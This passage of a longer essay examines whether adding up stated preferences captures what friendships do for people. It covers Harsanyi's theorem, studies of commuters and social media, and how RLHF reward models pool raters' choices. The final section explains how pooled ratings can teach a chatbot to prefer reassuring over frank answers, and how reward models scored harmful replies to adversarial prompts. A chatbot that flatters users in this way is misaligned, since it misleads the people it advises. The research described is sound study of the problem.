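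Suppose we instead give each person's top choice 2 points and their second choice 1. This always produces a consistent ranking, but it breaks the condition about pairs. Say Ben and Clara both rank the evening apart first, then the meal, then the film, while Dev ranks the meal first, then the evening apart, then the film. The evening apart beats the meal by 5 points to 4. If Dev then moves the film up to second place, the two tie at 4 points, though nobody has changed which of them they prefer. One might reply that Dev seems to prefer the meal more strongly if he ranks the film between the two. But then we are using rankings as a rough measure of strength, and we again need to know how Dev's strength of feeling compares with Ben's.

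Measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately does not solve the problem either. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if everyone has a utility scale but we cannot compare the scales. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with this because it concerns a single set of individual preferences, as Weymark points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). It doesn't specify what should happen to the weights if Dev's tastes change, so Arrow's condition about pairs does not apply to it. A rule that works for every possible group needs more information than rankings contain. If we can compare how much people gain and lose, Arrow's theorem is no objection to adding their preferences together.

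### What the sums are sums of

Even if we agree on the weights, Harsanyi's sum may not measure how well people's lives are going. Sen and Weymark both raise this objection. Ruth's utilities describe which gambles she would take, but they may not also measure her wellbeing. Arrow made the same point in a passage that Broome quotes, saying that if we used these utilities to distribute a society's income, people's tastes for gambling would determine the result.

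Suppose we could measure wellbeing directly, and that an evening alone gives Ruth 0 units of wellbeing, a visit from one friend 25, and a party with all her friends 100. Ruth dislikes risk, so she is indifferent between a guaranteed visit and an even chance of the party or an evening alone. Her utilities for the three evenings might then be 0, 5 and 10. The visit has half the utility of the party but brings only a quarter as much wellbeing. If Ann is just like Ruth, total utility is 10 whether each of them has a visit or one has a party while the other spends the evening alone. Yet total wellbeing is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

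Someone who adds utilities in this example is therefore not adding wellbeing. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, she is a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On their reading, the theorem still establishes an important link between the right attitude to risks with wellbeing and the right attitude to inequality. If risk to a person's wellbeing is bad for her in itself, we should give priority to the worse off, and if it is neutral, we should maximize total wellbeing.

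Weymark adds that expected utility theory does not require Ruth's scale. We could square all the numbers and still describe the same preferences if we changed the rule for combining them with probabilities, but the social formula would then no longer be a simple sum. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) objects that the theory describes only how people rank prospects, whereas utilitarians also need to know how large the differences are.

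Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, there was probably no precise fact about whether a visit brought half or a quarter as much wellbeing as a party. She compares wellbeing to the size of a box, where "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi gave "wellbeing" a precise meaning and then proved something about it. This is a reasonable defense if people had no firmer idea of wellbeing to begin with. But they seem to understand the claim that a guaranteed hour of something good is better for a person than an even chance of two hours or none, even if the good she gets is proportional to the hours. Under Harsanyi's definition, that claim cannot be true of wellbeing.

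Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a more formal reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing when no risk is involved, as the classical utilitarians did, and assume that he can extend this ranking to risky prospects while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. His ranking of outcomes must then follow both total wellbeing and a weighted sum of utilities. If what is at stake varies enough from person to person, this is possible only if each person's wellbeing and utility scales match, apart from their units and zero points. Anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of wellbeing.

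This shows the theorem can be relevant to utilitarianism, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Ruth's dislike of risk is reasonable. An observer who added up wellbeing in her case could not extend his ranking as Fleurbaey and Mongin assume, because he would have to contradict either expected utility theory or the preferences Ruth and Ann share.

Another way to measure wellbeing is to choose a unit of pleasure and ask how many units each other good is worth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method assumes each good adds to wellbeing independently. According to Hooker, friendship violates that assumption because understanding and affection are worth far more together than apart.

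### Adding what is good for people

*Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome, 1987) reinterprets the theorem as a claim about good rather than preferences. A ranking of what is better for each person replaces that person's preferences, and a ranking of what is better overall replaces society's. The Pareto principle becomes the claim that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The mathematics stays the same, but the conclusion is now that the general good is a sum of the good of individuals. If people always preferred what was better for them, the two versions would agree.

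The usual Pareto principle and Broome's version can give different results when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose all three housemates prefer an evening apart to a shared meal because each wrongly believes the others are sick of their company. The usual principle implies that the evening apart is better. In Broome's version, the meal can be better overall, because it may be better for all three. In *Weighing goods* (1991), Broome calls the usual principle "an ill-begotten hybrid". He thinks people's preferences can bear on what should happen, as they do in a democracy, and people's good bears on what is good overall, but the usual principle mixes the two.

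So someone can object to adding up preferences without objecting to adding up goods. A list theorist can count friendship as part of Ruth's good and then use Broome's version of the theorem. The theorist must still decide how much friendship counts, and a survey of preferences may be some of the best evidence for that.

Some critics of adding up goods deny that the two plans for the theater tickets are equally good. Ruth and Ann are sure to end up equal under one plan, while under the other, one of them is certain to miss out. If equality is good in itself, the first plan is better, even though each woman has the same chance of a ticket under both. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to another assumption, that the social ranking obeys expected utility theory. If there is only one ticket, and it is equally good for Ruth or Ann to have it, the theory implies that tossing a coin for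 it is no better than giving it to Ruth, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

These are serious objections to utilitarianism, but they have little to do with why friendship is good. The objections arise whether people benefit from friends because they want them or for some other reason.

### Wanting things for other people

Many of our preferences are about other people's lives. In the 1970s, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what we ourselves enjoy or have, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. One of his examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theater. Some people who never swim may support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if we count their preferences, each swimmer's interest in the pool counts more than once.

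This double counting is especially unfair to people without friends. Suppose a trip has one place left. Ann wants it with a strength of 5, and four friends each want her to have it with a strength of 2, for a total of 13. A man with no friends wants it with a strength of 8. Ann gets the place even though he wants it more than she does, because no one else wants him to have it.

If we count only personal preferences, he gets the place. But friends and parents care a lot about how other people's lives go, so this rule ignores much of what matters to them. The rule is also hard to apply, because Ruth's wish to have dinner with Ann is partly a wish about Ann's evening.

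If we add up goods instead of preferences, we ask whether Ann's trip would be good *for* her four friends. According to Heathwood, it may well be, if they are really delighted for her. On Parfit's Success Theory, it mostly would not be, because their desires are not about their own lives. Asking this seems a better way to decide what to count than excluding every external preference, though people who disagree about wellbeing will reach different answers.

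Malicious preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose nine villagers would each get a small pleasure, worth 1, from seeing a tenth shut out of the hall, and going in is worth 8 to him. The total then favors keeping him out by 9 to 8. Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding malicious preferences, on the grounds that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. The London Review of Books' *Human Welfare* calls cleaning up preferences in this way "idealisation", and treats it as a characteristic device of utilitarians.

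The exception is sensible, but it relies on a moral judgment that does not come from adding up preferences. Adding up goods instead does not automatically avoid the problem, since the nine villagers' pleasure may be good for them. We would then have to either exclude part of their good from the sum or accept that some ways of increasing the total are wrong.

### Values without a common scale

Expected utility theory also assumes that a person can compare any two options, but some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes utility functions for hiding this possibility. The paper focuses mainly on AI systems, some of which learn from the pooled ratings of many people, but the problem arises for anyone who represents a person's values by a single number.

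Suppose that Ruth can spend the evening with a friend, which scores 5 for company and 1 for work, or at her desk, which scores 1 for company and 5 for work. She thinks that company should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, and nothing about her values makes the answer more precise. The evening with a friend scores higher at 60%, by 3.4 to 2.6, and lower by the same margin at 40%, so neither evening is better for her.

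The two evenings are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly more productive evening at the desk would be better than the evening with a friend. But even if we raise the desk evening's score for work to 5.2, its total is still lower when friendship gets 60% of the weight, at 2.68 against 3.4.

Adding can still be useful. An evening that scores 6 for company and 2 for work beats the one with a friend whatever the weights are. Similarly, one policy may be better than another on every reasonable weighting of everyone's values. For other pairs of policies, we would have to say that neither is better. This is hard to see when a survey collects only one number from each person, because people have to pick a weight on the spot and the total looks more precise than their values are.

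Raz thought that refusing to make certain comparisons is part of friendship. Someone who would end a friendship for enough money is not, on his view, capable of real friendship. If Ruth declines to tell an interviewer how much money she would accept never to see Ann again, she may still have understood the question. An analyst could leave her answer blank or record an infinite price, but neither would be accurate, since she might still move abroad for a job and see Ann much less. Adding up goods instead of preferences has the same problem, because a list theorist would also have to put the friendship and the job on one scale.

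### Two people and two phones

Relational goods cause another difficulty, which arises even when people make no mistakes and we know how to compare them. Ruth and Ann are having dinner. Each can talk or look at her phone, and how good the evening is for each depends on what both of them do. The first number in each cell is Ruth's and the second is Ann's:

| | Ann talks | Ann uses her phone |
|---|---|---|
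| Ruth talks | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Ruth uses her phone | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ruth and Ann would both like a conversation best, but each would rather look at her own phone than talk to someone who is looking at a screen. If Ruth expects Ann to use her phone, she gets 1 from talking and 2 from her own phone, so she chooses the phone. Ann reasons the same way. Suppose a researcher asks them separately what they would rather do at dinner. Both sincerely say they would rather use their phones. The researcher concludes that phones are best for them, though the evening is worth a total of 4 to them with phones and 6 with a conversation.

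Neither woman's scale caused this error. If we double all of Ruth's numbers, both women still choose their phones, and the conversation is still better for both. They were not misinformed either, since each correctly expected the other to use her phone. Neither has to be very pessimistic to choose the phone. If p is the probability that Ann will talk, talking is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p to Ruth on average, so she should talk only if p is more than one half.

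A preferentist, who measures what is good for people by their preferences, can reply that the researcher should have asked Ruth and Ann whether they would rather both talk or both use their phones. They would have agreed on talking. Economists have reported a similar pattern after asking students about quitting social media alone or together. The reply is correct, and it fits Harsanyi's theorem. According to Greaves, the outcomes in the theorem have to be specific enough to settle everything that matters to anyone's wellbeing. "Ruth uses her phone" is not specific enough, because it leaves out what Ann does.

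The simple proof with the theater tickets does not quite cover this case. Ruth can have a ticket when Ann has none, but she can't have a conversation with Ann unless Ann has it too. Harsanyi's own proof relied on recombining people's outcomes freely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do not think this matters, because moral theories can consider merely possible situations, but a conversation that only one of the two people has is impossible. The theorem still holds, because mathematicians have proved it without this assumption, and Fleurbaey and Mongin deliberately allow for services that people exchange. Without it, though, the weights may not be unique. If Ruth and Ann always gain equally from each other's company and nothing else is at stake, weights of 3 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 2.

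So relational goods are not a counterexample to Harsanyi, but they do make it harder to collect the right preferences. If ten people at a party can each talk or use a phone, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and with thirty people there are more than a billion. A real survey can ask about only a few of these, so whoever writes the questions needs some idea of which combinations matter. She might ask about the combination where everyone talks because she already suspects that conversation is good for people.

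Asking about joint outcomes also brings back external preferences. Perhaps 1 of the 3 points Ruth gets from the conversation reflects her wish that Ann enjoy herself, and 1 of Ann's 3 reflects the same wish for Ruth. If we exclude external preferences, the conversation is worth only 2 to each of them, no better than an evening on their phones. Dworkin's rule is meant to stop popular people from counting for more than their share, but here it would remove what makes the dinner better than two evenings alone.

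Finally, preferences about joint outcomes can adapt to circumstances, as Ruth's did in the town where nobody would befriend her. Suppose that after ten years of dinners with phones, Ruth and Ann rate an evening of conversation at only 1.5 each. Phones then have the higher total, 4 to 3, even if we ask about joint outcomes. If Ruth and Ann still chose their phones after a month of talking again, even a preferentist who counts informed preferences would have no objection to the phones, but a list theorist could say that the two had lost something good.

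## Do stated preferences track what relationships do for people?

Ruth and Ann are imaginary, so their cases can't show whether real people choose badly about company. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to find out. Epley (2026), a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thinks of social connection as a choice, like exercising or eating junk food, that people may or may not make wisely.

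To find out, researchers have to compare what people prefer or expect with some other measure of how things go for them. Most of the experiments measure mood. Hedonists will think mood is the right measure, while other theorists can treat it as one of several signs that someone is doing well.

### Talking to strangers

For *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some train commuters near Chicago to talk to a stranger on the way to work, some to sit in solitude and some to do whatever they normally did. The commuters who talked reported the most positive journeys. Other commuters, who only imagined the three journeys, expected talking to be the least pleasant. More than a hundred people took part on the trains, and their conversations lasted 14 minutes on average (Engelking, 2014, *You'd Be Happier If You Talked to Strangers More Often*). The Psychologist reports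 that both introverts and extraverts enjoyed talking.

Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, in *Hello, stranger?*, repeated the experiment on trains in and out of London, where people have a reputation for being reserved. In 2016, when someone began handing out "Tube Chat?" badges on the Underground, volunteers from a rival campaign gave out badges telling people not to even think about talking to them. The researchers recruited 466 commuters at four stations and gave each a £10 gift card for completing two surveys, which 383 did. Before boarding, commuters learned whether they were to talk, sit alone or do as usual, and predicted how happy, sad and pleasant their journey would be compared with normal. Afterwards they rated the journey itself. The averages, on a scale from −3 to 3, were:

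| | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

In London, as in Chicago, talking produced the best journeys, by about half a standard deviation. Commuters who did what they always did also rated the journey as better than normal, perhaps because of the gift card. Unlike the Chicagoans, the Londoners expected talking to be best, and they only slightly underestimated how good it would be. But only 14.4% of them said they regularly talked to other commuters, so their predictions were a better guide to what they would enjoy than their habits were.

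The explanation was an accidental difference in wording. Schroeder and colleagues had unknowingly worked from an early draft of the Chicago instructions, so the Londoners imagined having a conversation, whereas the Chicago commuters had imagined *trying* to have one. In a follow-up with 148 commuters, people who imagined a successful conversation rated their expected journey 1.00 on the same scale, while those who imagined trying to start one rated it only 0.48. The wording did not affect what people expected from sitting alone or doing as usual.

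People apparently held back because they thought nobody would want to talk to them. On average, they guessed that only 25% of their fellow passengers would be willing. In the earlier London experiment, 78% of the commuters asked to talk managed to have a conversation. Each had to find only one willing passenger, so this does not prove that 78% of passengers are willing. But judging by their comments, those who failed had not been refused. They had trouble finding someone, or gave up when they saw the phones and earplugs. "So I chickened out," one wrote. Someone who expects a refusal will keep quiet, as Ruth does when she expects Ann to look at her phone, so a carriage full of such people looks the same as one where everyone wants to be left alone.

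A survey of these commuters could therefore give opposite results depending on its wording. Those in the follow-up rated their interest in talking to a fellow passenger at 2.57 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, which a planner would take as strong support for quiet carriages. But if the planner had asked them to imagine a successful conversation, they would have said it would improve the journey more than sitting alone.

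They may also have had good reasons for their low interest. Some people want to sleep, and The Psychologist suggests that regular commuters may fear getting stuck with the same person every day. A one-journey experiment cannot show whether that fear is justified. The London results may also leave out the people who would have hated talking most, because about 11% of those asked to talk dropped out on hearing the instructions, compared with about 1% of those asked to sit alone.

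### Strangers and friends

It is less clear what these findings show about friendship. Epley said in Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong* that connecting with strangers on a train may not bring the long-term benefits of connecting with friends. People also seem to predict their conversations with friends more accurately than those with strangers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that this is because people can take a friend's interest for granted. If so, the commuters' mistake is mainly about starting relationships, and it may do the most harm to people who have no friends yet.

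In another experiment, closer to Ruth's situation, people considered getting back in touch with an old friend, and most said they would rather type than talk. When the researchers randomly assigned them to type or talk, those who talked felt more connected, according to Epley in the Independent on Saturday's *The mental health benefit of striking up conversations with strangers* (2026). Most participants had said they preferred the option that did less for the friendship, at least that day.

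Still, how people feel after one conversation is a poor measure of what a relationship does for them. In a 2007 laboratory study described by Schroeder and colleagues, people expected to enjoy talking to their romantic partner more than to a stranger of the opposite sex, but they enjoyed both equally. Few people would conclude from this that a stranger was as good for them as their partner. The benefits of having a partner or an old friend build up over years, and researchers can't randomly assign people to decades-long friendships.

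### Wanting everyone to leave

Commuters who keep quiet misjudge each other, but students on social media may end up in a situation they do not want even if they judge each other correctly. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than a thousand American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices.

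Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed on the platform. Economists would normally take such figures as the benefit that people get from a product. But users would also pay an average of $28 to have all students at their university, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 to have them all off Instagram.

These answers are consistent. Let U(on, on) be how well off a TikTok user is, in dollars, when she and the others are all on the platform, and let U(off, on) be how well off she is when only she has left. Then:

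- U(on, on) − U(off, on) = 59
- U(on, on) − U(off, off) = −28
- So U(off, on) − U(off, off) = −28 − 59 = −87

For her, being the only one to leave TikTok for a month is $87 worse than a month in which nobody has it. The same calculation gives $57 for Instagram. So a large part of the apparent benefit of using the platform is avoiding being left out. Ruth and Ann fell into much the same trap with their phones.

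The study has limits. It covers a four-week absence of TikTok at one university, not its permanent disappearance everywhere, and students are more likely than most people to have their whole social life on one platform. The averages also hide disagreement, since some students would be sorry to see TikTok go. And a student who pays for everyone to leave may partly be thinking of what is good for the others, so the $28 need not measure only her own gain. In the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues still report that the platforms appear to benefit students by the standard measure but to harm them once the effects on non-users are included.

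None of this counts against preferences in general, because the only evidence that the platforms make students worse off is how much the students would pay to be rid of them.

### Asking about more than happiness

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones have studied which questions to ask people about their preferences, and their work is the best empirical defense of asking people what they want. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), they put hypothetical choices to about 2,700 people, including patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Respondents said which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought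 they would choose.

The two answers agreed about 83% of the time, though the figure varied a lot between choices. When they disagreed, people were usually considering something else, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their social status or their family's happiness. So someone in the commuter experiments who turns down the more pleasant option has not necessarily made a mistake, because she may care more about something other than a pleasant journey.

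But both answers came from the same person at the same time. The Chicago commuters might have said that silence would make them happier and that they would choose it, and those answers would have agreed even though the prediction was wrong. The 83% shows that people mostly intend to choose what they expect to make them happy, but it is little evidence that their expectations are right.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, this time with Nichole Szembrot, proposed a way to build an index of wellbeing out of stated preferences. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of a good life from philosophy, psychology and economics, including the quality of people's relationships. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options, each of which improved some aspects more than others. From these choices they estimated how much a small improvement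 in each aspect was worth. If Δa₁ is the change in a person's rating of one aspect over the past year, and m₁ is the weight that the choices imply for it, then

change in wellbeing ≈ m₁Δa₁ + m₂Δa₂ + …

Suppose Ruth's choices imply a weight of 4 for close relationships and 2 for calm. Over a year her rating for relationships falls by 2 and her rating for calm rises by 3, so the index changes by (4 × −2) + (2 × 3) = −2. Her life has gone slightly worse by a standard that comes entirely from her own preferences, even if she would say she likes living this way.

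The respondents gave some of the highest weights to family, along with health, security, freedom and living by their values. So people do not seem to undervalue relationships, at least family ones, when they consider what they want from life. The method also avoids the commuters' mistake, because respondents judge how much they would value better relationships, not whether to speak to the person in the next seat.

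The choices are also hypothetical, and people may favor their families partly because it sounds bad not to. Many of the 136 aspects overlap, so an index that added them all up could count the same thing several times. More importantly, the index uses each person's own weights. If Ruth had stopped caring about friends after ten years in the unfriendly town, her weight for friendship would be close to zero, and their absence would barely lower her score. Using the average American's weight instead would correct this, but then her wellbeing would depend on what other people wanted.

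### Longer lives

Studying death rates might avoid these questions, because they don't depend on what people say. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that had followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. The participants' average age at the start was 63.9, and about 29% died during the studies.

People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving. Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, so if 33 of every 100 people with weak ties died, about 25 of every 100 with strong ties would have died. That is a large difference, which Holt-Lunstad and colleagues compare with the effect of smoking. The odds were 91% higher for people who did well on broad measures of social integration, which combine several kinds of tie, but only about 19% higher for people who lived with someone.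 Results varied widely between studies. One French study of 3,495 people implies that those with stronger ties had about five times the odds of survival, while in some other studies stronger ties made no difference or went with slightly worse odds.

Some of the association may not be causal, since people who are already ill often see less of their friends. To keep the studies comparable, Holt-Lunstad and colleagues used the estimate with the fewest statistical controls when a study offered several, which makes it harder to rule out such explanations. They also mention that early clinical trials in this area were disappointing. They excluded studies of the support that people *give*, so the results don't measure what someone gains by being a good friend.

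The German review *Loneliness as health risk* summarizes a later analysis in which socially isolated people were 29% more likely to die than others, lonely people 26% more likely, and people living alone 32% more likely. The hermit isn't lonely, but he is isolated and lives alone, so he should perhaps not assume that contentment protects him. But we can't tell from these figures whether it does, because they don't separate out isolated people who chose isolation and are glad of it.

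The Global Flourishing Study tries to measure how lives are going more broadly. Its first results cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories (VanderWeele, Johnson et al., 2025). The study's index averages answers to twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Married people tended to score higher than people who were separated or divorced. People who remembered getting on well with their parents as children also tended to score higher. The results come from a single round of surveys, so they depend on people's memories of childhood and cannot show that marriage makes people flourish. Happier people may also be more likely to marry, or to remember their parents fondly.

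The index includes relationships because its designers judged that they are part of flourishing. That judgment may well be right, but the survey did not establish it. One of the survey's two questions about relationships asks whether they are as satisfying as the person would want them to be. This in effect measures whether people are getting what they want, so the hermit could give himself a 10 if he is content with his solitude.

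Correlations between relationships and health or happiness can at most support the claim that relationships are good as a means. If friends help people live longer, and living longer is good, then friends are useful in the way that vaccines are. Even a large study that ruled out other causes could not show that relationships are good in themselves. Hooker asks us to compare two lives that are equal in pleasure, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. If a statistician found pairs of people who were alike in all these ways, but only one of each pair had close friends, her measurements would not settle whether that person was better off.

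### Mistakes about means

A desire theorist can accept nearly all these findings. On her reading, people are usually right about their ends and often wrong about the means. The commuters want a pleasant journey and don't want to be snubbed. They keep quiet because they think others will snub them, and they would talk if they knew this was unlikely. They don't need new desires, and they need far less information than theories of fully informed preference require. Schroeder and colleagues report that students in a dining hall were more likely to talk to strangers when they could wear wristbands showing whether they were open to conversation.

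The same reading fits the evidence about mortality. Most people want to live, but Holt-Lunstad and colleagues complained in 2010 that neither the public nor major health organizations recognized weak relationships as a risk. Someone who lets her friendships lapse without knowing the risk is like the thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. Bursztyn's students, however, need no correction, because they know what they want but cannot get it by acting alone.

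The work on happiness and choice even gives desire theorists some support against hedonists. If people knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of purpose or family, a desire theorist can say it may be the better life for them, because it has more of what they want. A list theorist can say the same, because she thinks purpose and family life are good for people whether or not they want them. Some of these choices may also have been sacrifices, in which people accepted a life that was worse for them.

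Some mistakes are harder to describe as mistakes about means. In another experiment Schroeder and colleagues mention, people talked repeatedly to the same stranger and underestimated how much they would go on enjoying it. If they wanted only enjoyment, they were wrong about how to get it. But suppose that after several conversations someone begins to want this particular person's company for its own sake. She could not have had that desire beforehand, so correcting her beliefs about means would not have revealed it. On a summative desire theory, the desire still counts once she has it, so the friendship can turn out to be good for her. But even on that theory, a survey on the first day would have missed this good, however honest and well informed her answers were.

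It is hard to think of a finding that a desire theorist could not accommodate. It would have to show that people were worse off without friends even though they wanted none, had true beliefs about what friends would bring them, and would never have come to want any. Researchers could measure such people's moods, health and lifespans. If the friendless people were gloomier or died sooner, a desire theorist would reply that they presumably wanted to be cheerful and alive. If they were just as cheerful and lived just as long, she would say that they had lost nothing, and a list theorist could not use the data to prove her wrong.

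## What do AI systems learn when they are trained on people's ratings?

Companies that develop AI chatbots also collect people's stated preferences, in the form of ratings, and use them to train the chatbots. Many people now ask chatbots about their friends and partners, so if the ratings leave out something about relationships, the advice may leave it out too.

### From ratings to scores

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. The likeliest continuation may be a useless or dangerous answer, so developers train the model further. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose Ruth has quarreled with Ann and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. Developers who use RLHF train on questions like hers in four steps:

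- The model writes two answers. One might tell Ruth that she did nothing wrong, and the other might suggest that she apologize.
- A rater, who is usually not the person who asked, says which answer is better.
- After collecting many such comparisons, the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They choose the scores that best predict the raters' choices.
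- They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score as highly as possible.

If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, developers usually assume that

P(a rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two answers have the same score, raters should choose each half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if 2 points higher, 88% of the time. So if 73% of raters choose the answer that reassures Ruth, and developers compare only these two, the reassuring answer will score 1 point higher.

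This assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, treats the other 27% as if they shared everyone else's values and made a mistake. But they may have chosen differently because they once lost a friend by not apologizing.

### Pooling the raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot take into account, its fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The ranking is the same as if each rater ranked all the answers and gave each one a point for every answer below it.

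Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers for Ruth, which are reassuring, frank and vague. Of 100 raters, 60 like the frank answer best, then the reassuring one, then the vague one. The other 40 like the reassuring answer best, then the vague one, then the frank one. The table shows how many raters prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

| | Reassuring | Frank | Vague | Average |
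|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | – | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Frank | 60 | – | 60 | 60 |
| Vague | 0 | 40 | – | 20 |

The frank answer beats each other answer by 60 to 40, but the reassuring answer has the highest average share of votes across its comparisons. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures, the reassuring answer scores about 0.3 points more than the frank one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose reassurance over frankness, but only 40% do. If the developers had left out the vague answer, which nobody likes best, the frank answer would have scored higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head.

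Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20 poorer users each gain 10, telling everyone about the grant does 200 units of good and 80 of harm. But 80% of the raters prefer answers that don't mention it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always avoid such mistakes, however many comparisons it has.

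They also note that the method works well if raters differ only through random errors that affect every answer in the same way. The scores will then usually rank the answers by their average benefit. Giving less weight to strong feelings also has some merit, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs from a fixed set of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that in real training, a language model can write endlessly many answers and keeps changing while developers collect ratings. The Borda count is therefore an idealized description of RLHF.

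Raters can also differ because they are answering different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. A reward model fitted to the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one fitted to the harmlessness ratings did so in 3.7%. A model fitted to both sets together did so in 25.1%. They reduced this to 13.4% by estimating a range of scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range.

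The same could happen with Ruth's question. If some raters judge which answer she would like to read, and others judge which would help her stay friends with Ann, the pooled score will measure neither.

### Newer methods

One newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to fit the comparisons. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, such methods still imply some rule for combining people's choices, even if nobody picked it deliberately.

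The comparisons may not come from people either. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes training on preferences that language models generate. In a related method called Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. Developers also train models on math and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion, which it can't do for a question like whether Ruth should apologize.

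AI raters are cheap and quick, but their ratings do not establish what a good answer is. If a language model rates the reassuring answer higher, we still have to ask whether the people who wrote its instructions or its training text had good judgement about friendship.

### What the ratings are about

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual way of thinking about these methods "preferentist". They have in mind a cluster of four claims, and say that most work on aligning AI with human values assumes at least two of them:

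- People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences. (Harsanyi's theorem is the usual argument for this.)

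None of these four claims is about what makes a life go well. A desire theorist can deny the first if she thinks people often act against what they want, and the third if she thinks a chatbot should refuse to help someone take revenge. So even if all four are false, friendship may still be good for Ruth because she wants it.

For anyone who wants to measure wellbeing, a more damaging criticism is that "preference" can mean several things. Elicited preferences are whatever a training method collects. Welfare preferences are about a person's own good, and all-things-considered preferences take into account everything that matters to her, including morality. Ruth, still angry, might click on the answer that says Ann was to blame. She might also think that her own life would go better if they made up, and believe that she owes Ann an apology even if Ann never speaks to her again. Developers who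 record only the click will learn her elicited preference and may mistake it for one of the others.

Developers ask most raters to judge whether an answer follows the instructions, or is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than to choose the answer they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", since the rater is judging whether something is a good answer, much as one might judge whether something is a good umbrella. They conclude that RLHF already trains chatbots to meet standards for a particular job, although developers describe it as satisfying human preferences.

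RLHF can be partly defended on the grounds that its ratings were only meant to measure the quality of answers, not wellbeing. But "helpful" is ambiguous when the question is about someone's life. An answer can help Ruth write the cutting message to Ann that she asked for and still leave Ruth worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. They doubt that it is adequate for an assistant that advises someone across her whole life.

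### Ninety-four papers on values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Google, examined how 94 papers about aligning AI with human values use these words. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. And 91% did not say whose values they meant. One paper that did was the one on using RLHF to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which says the method aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and researchers.

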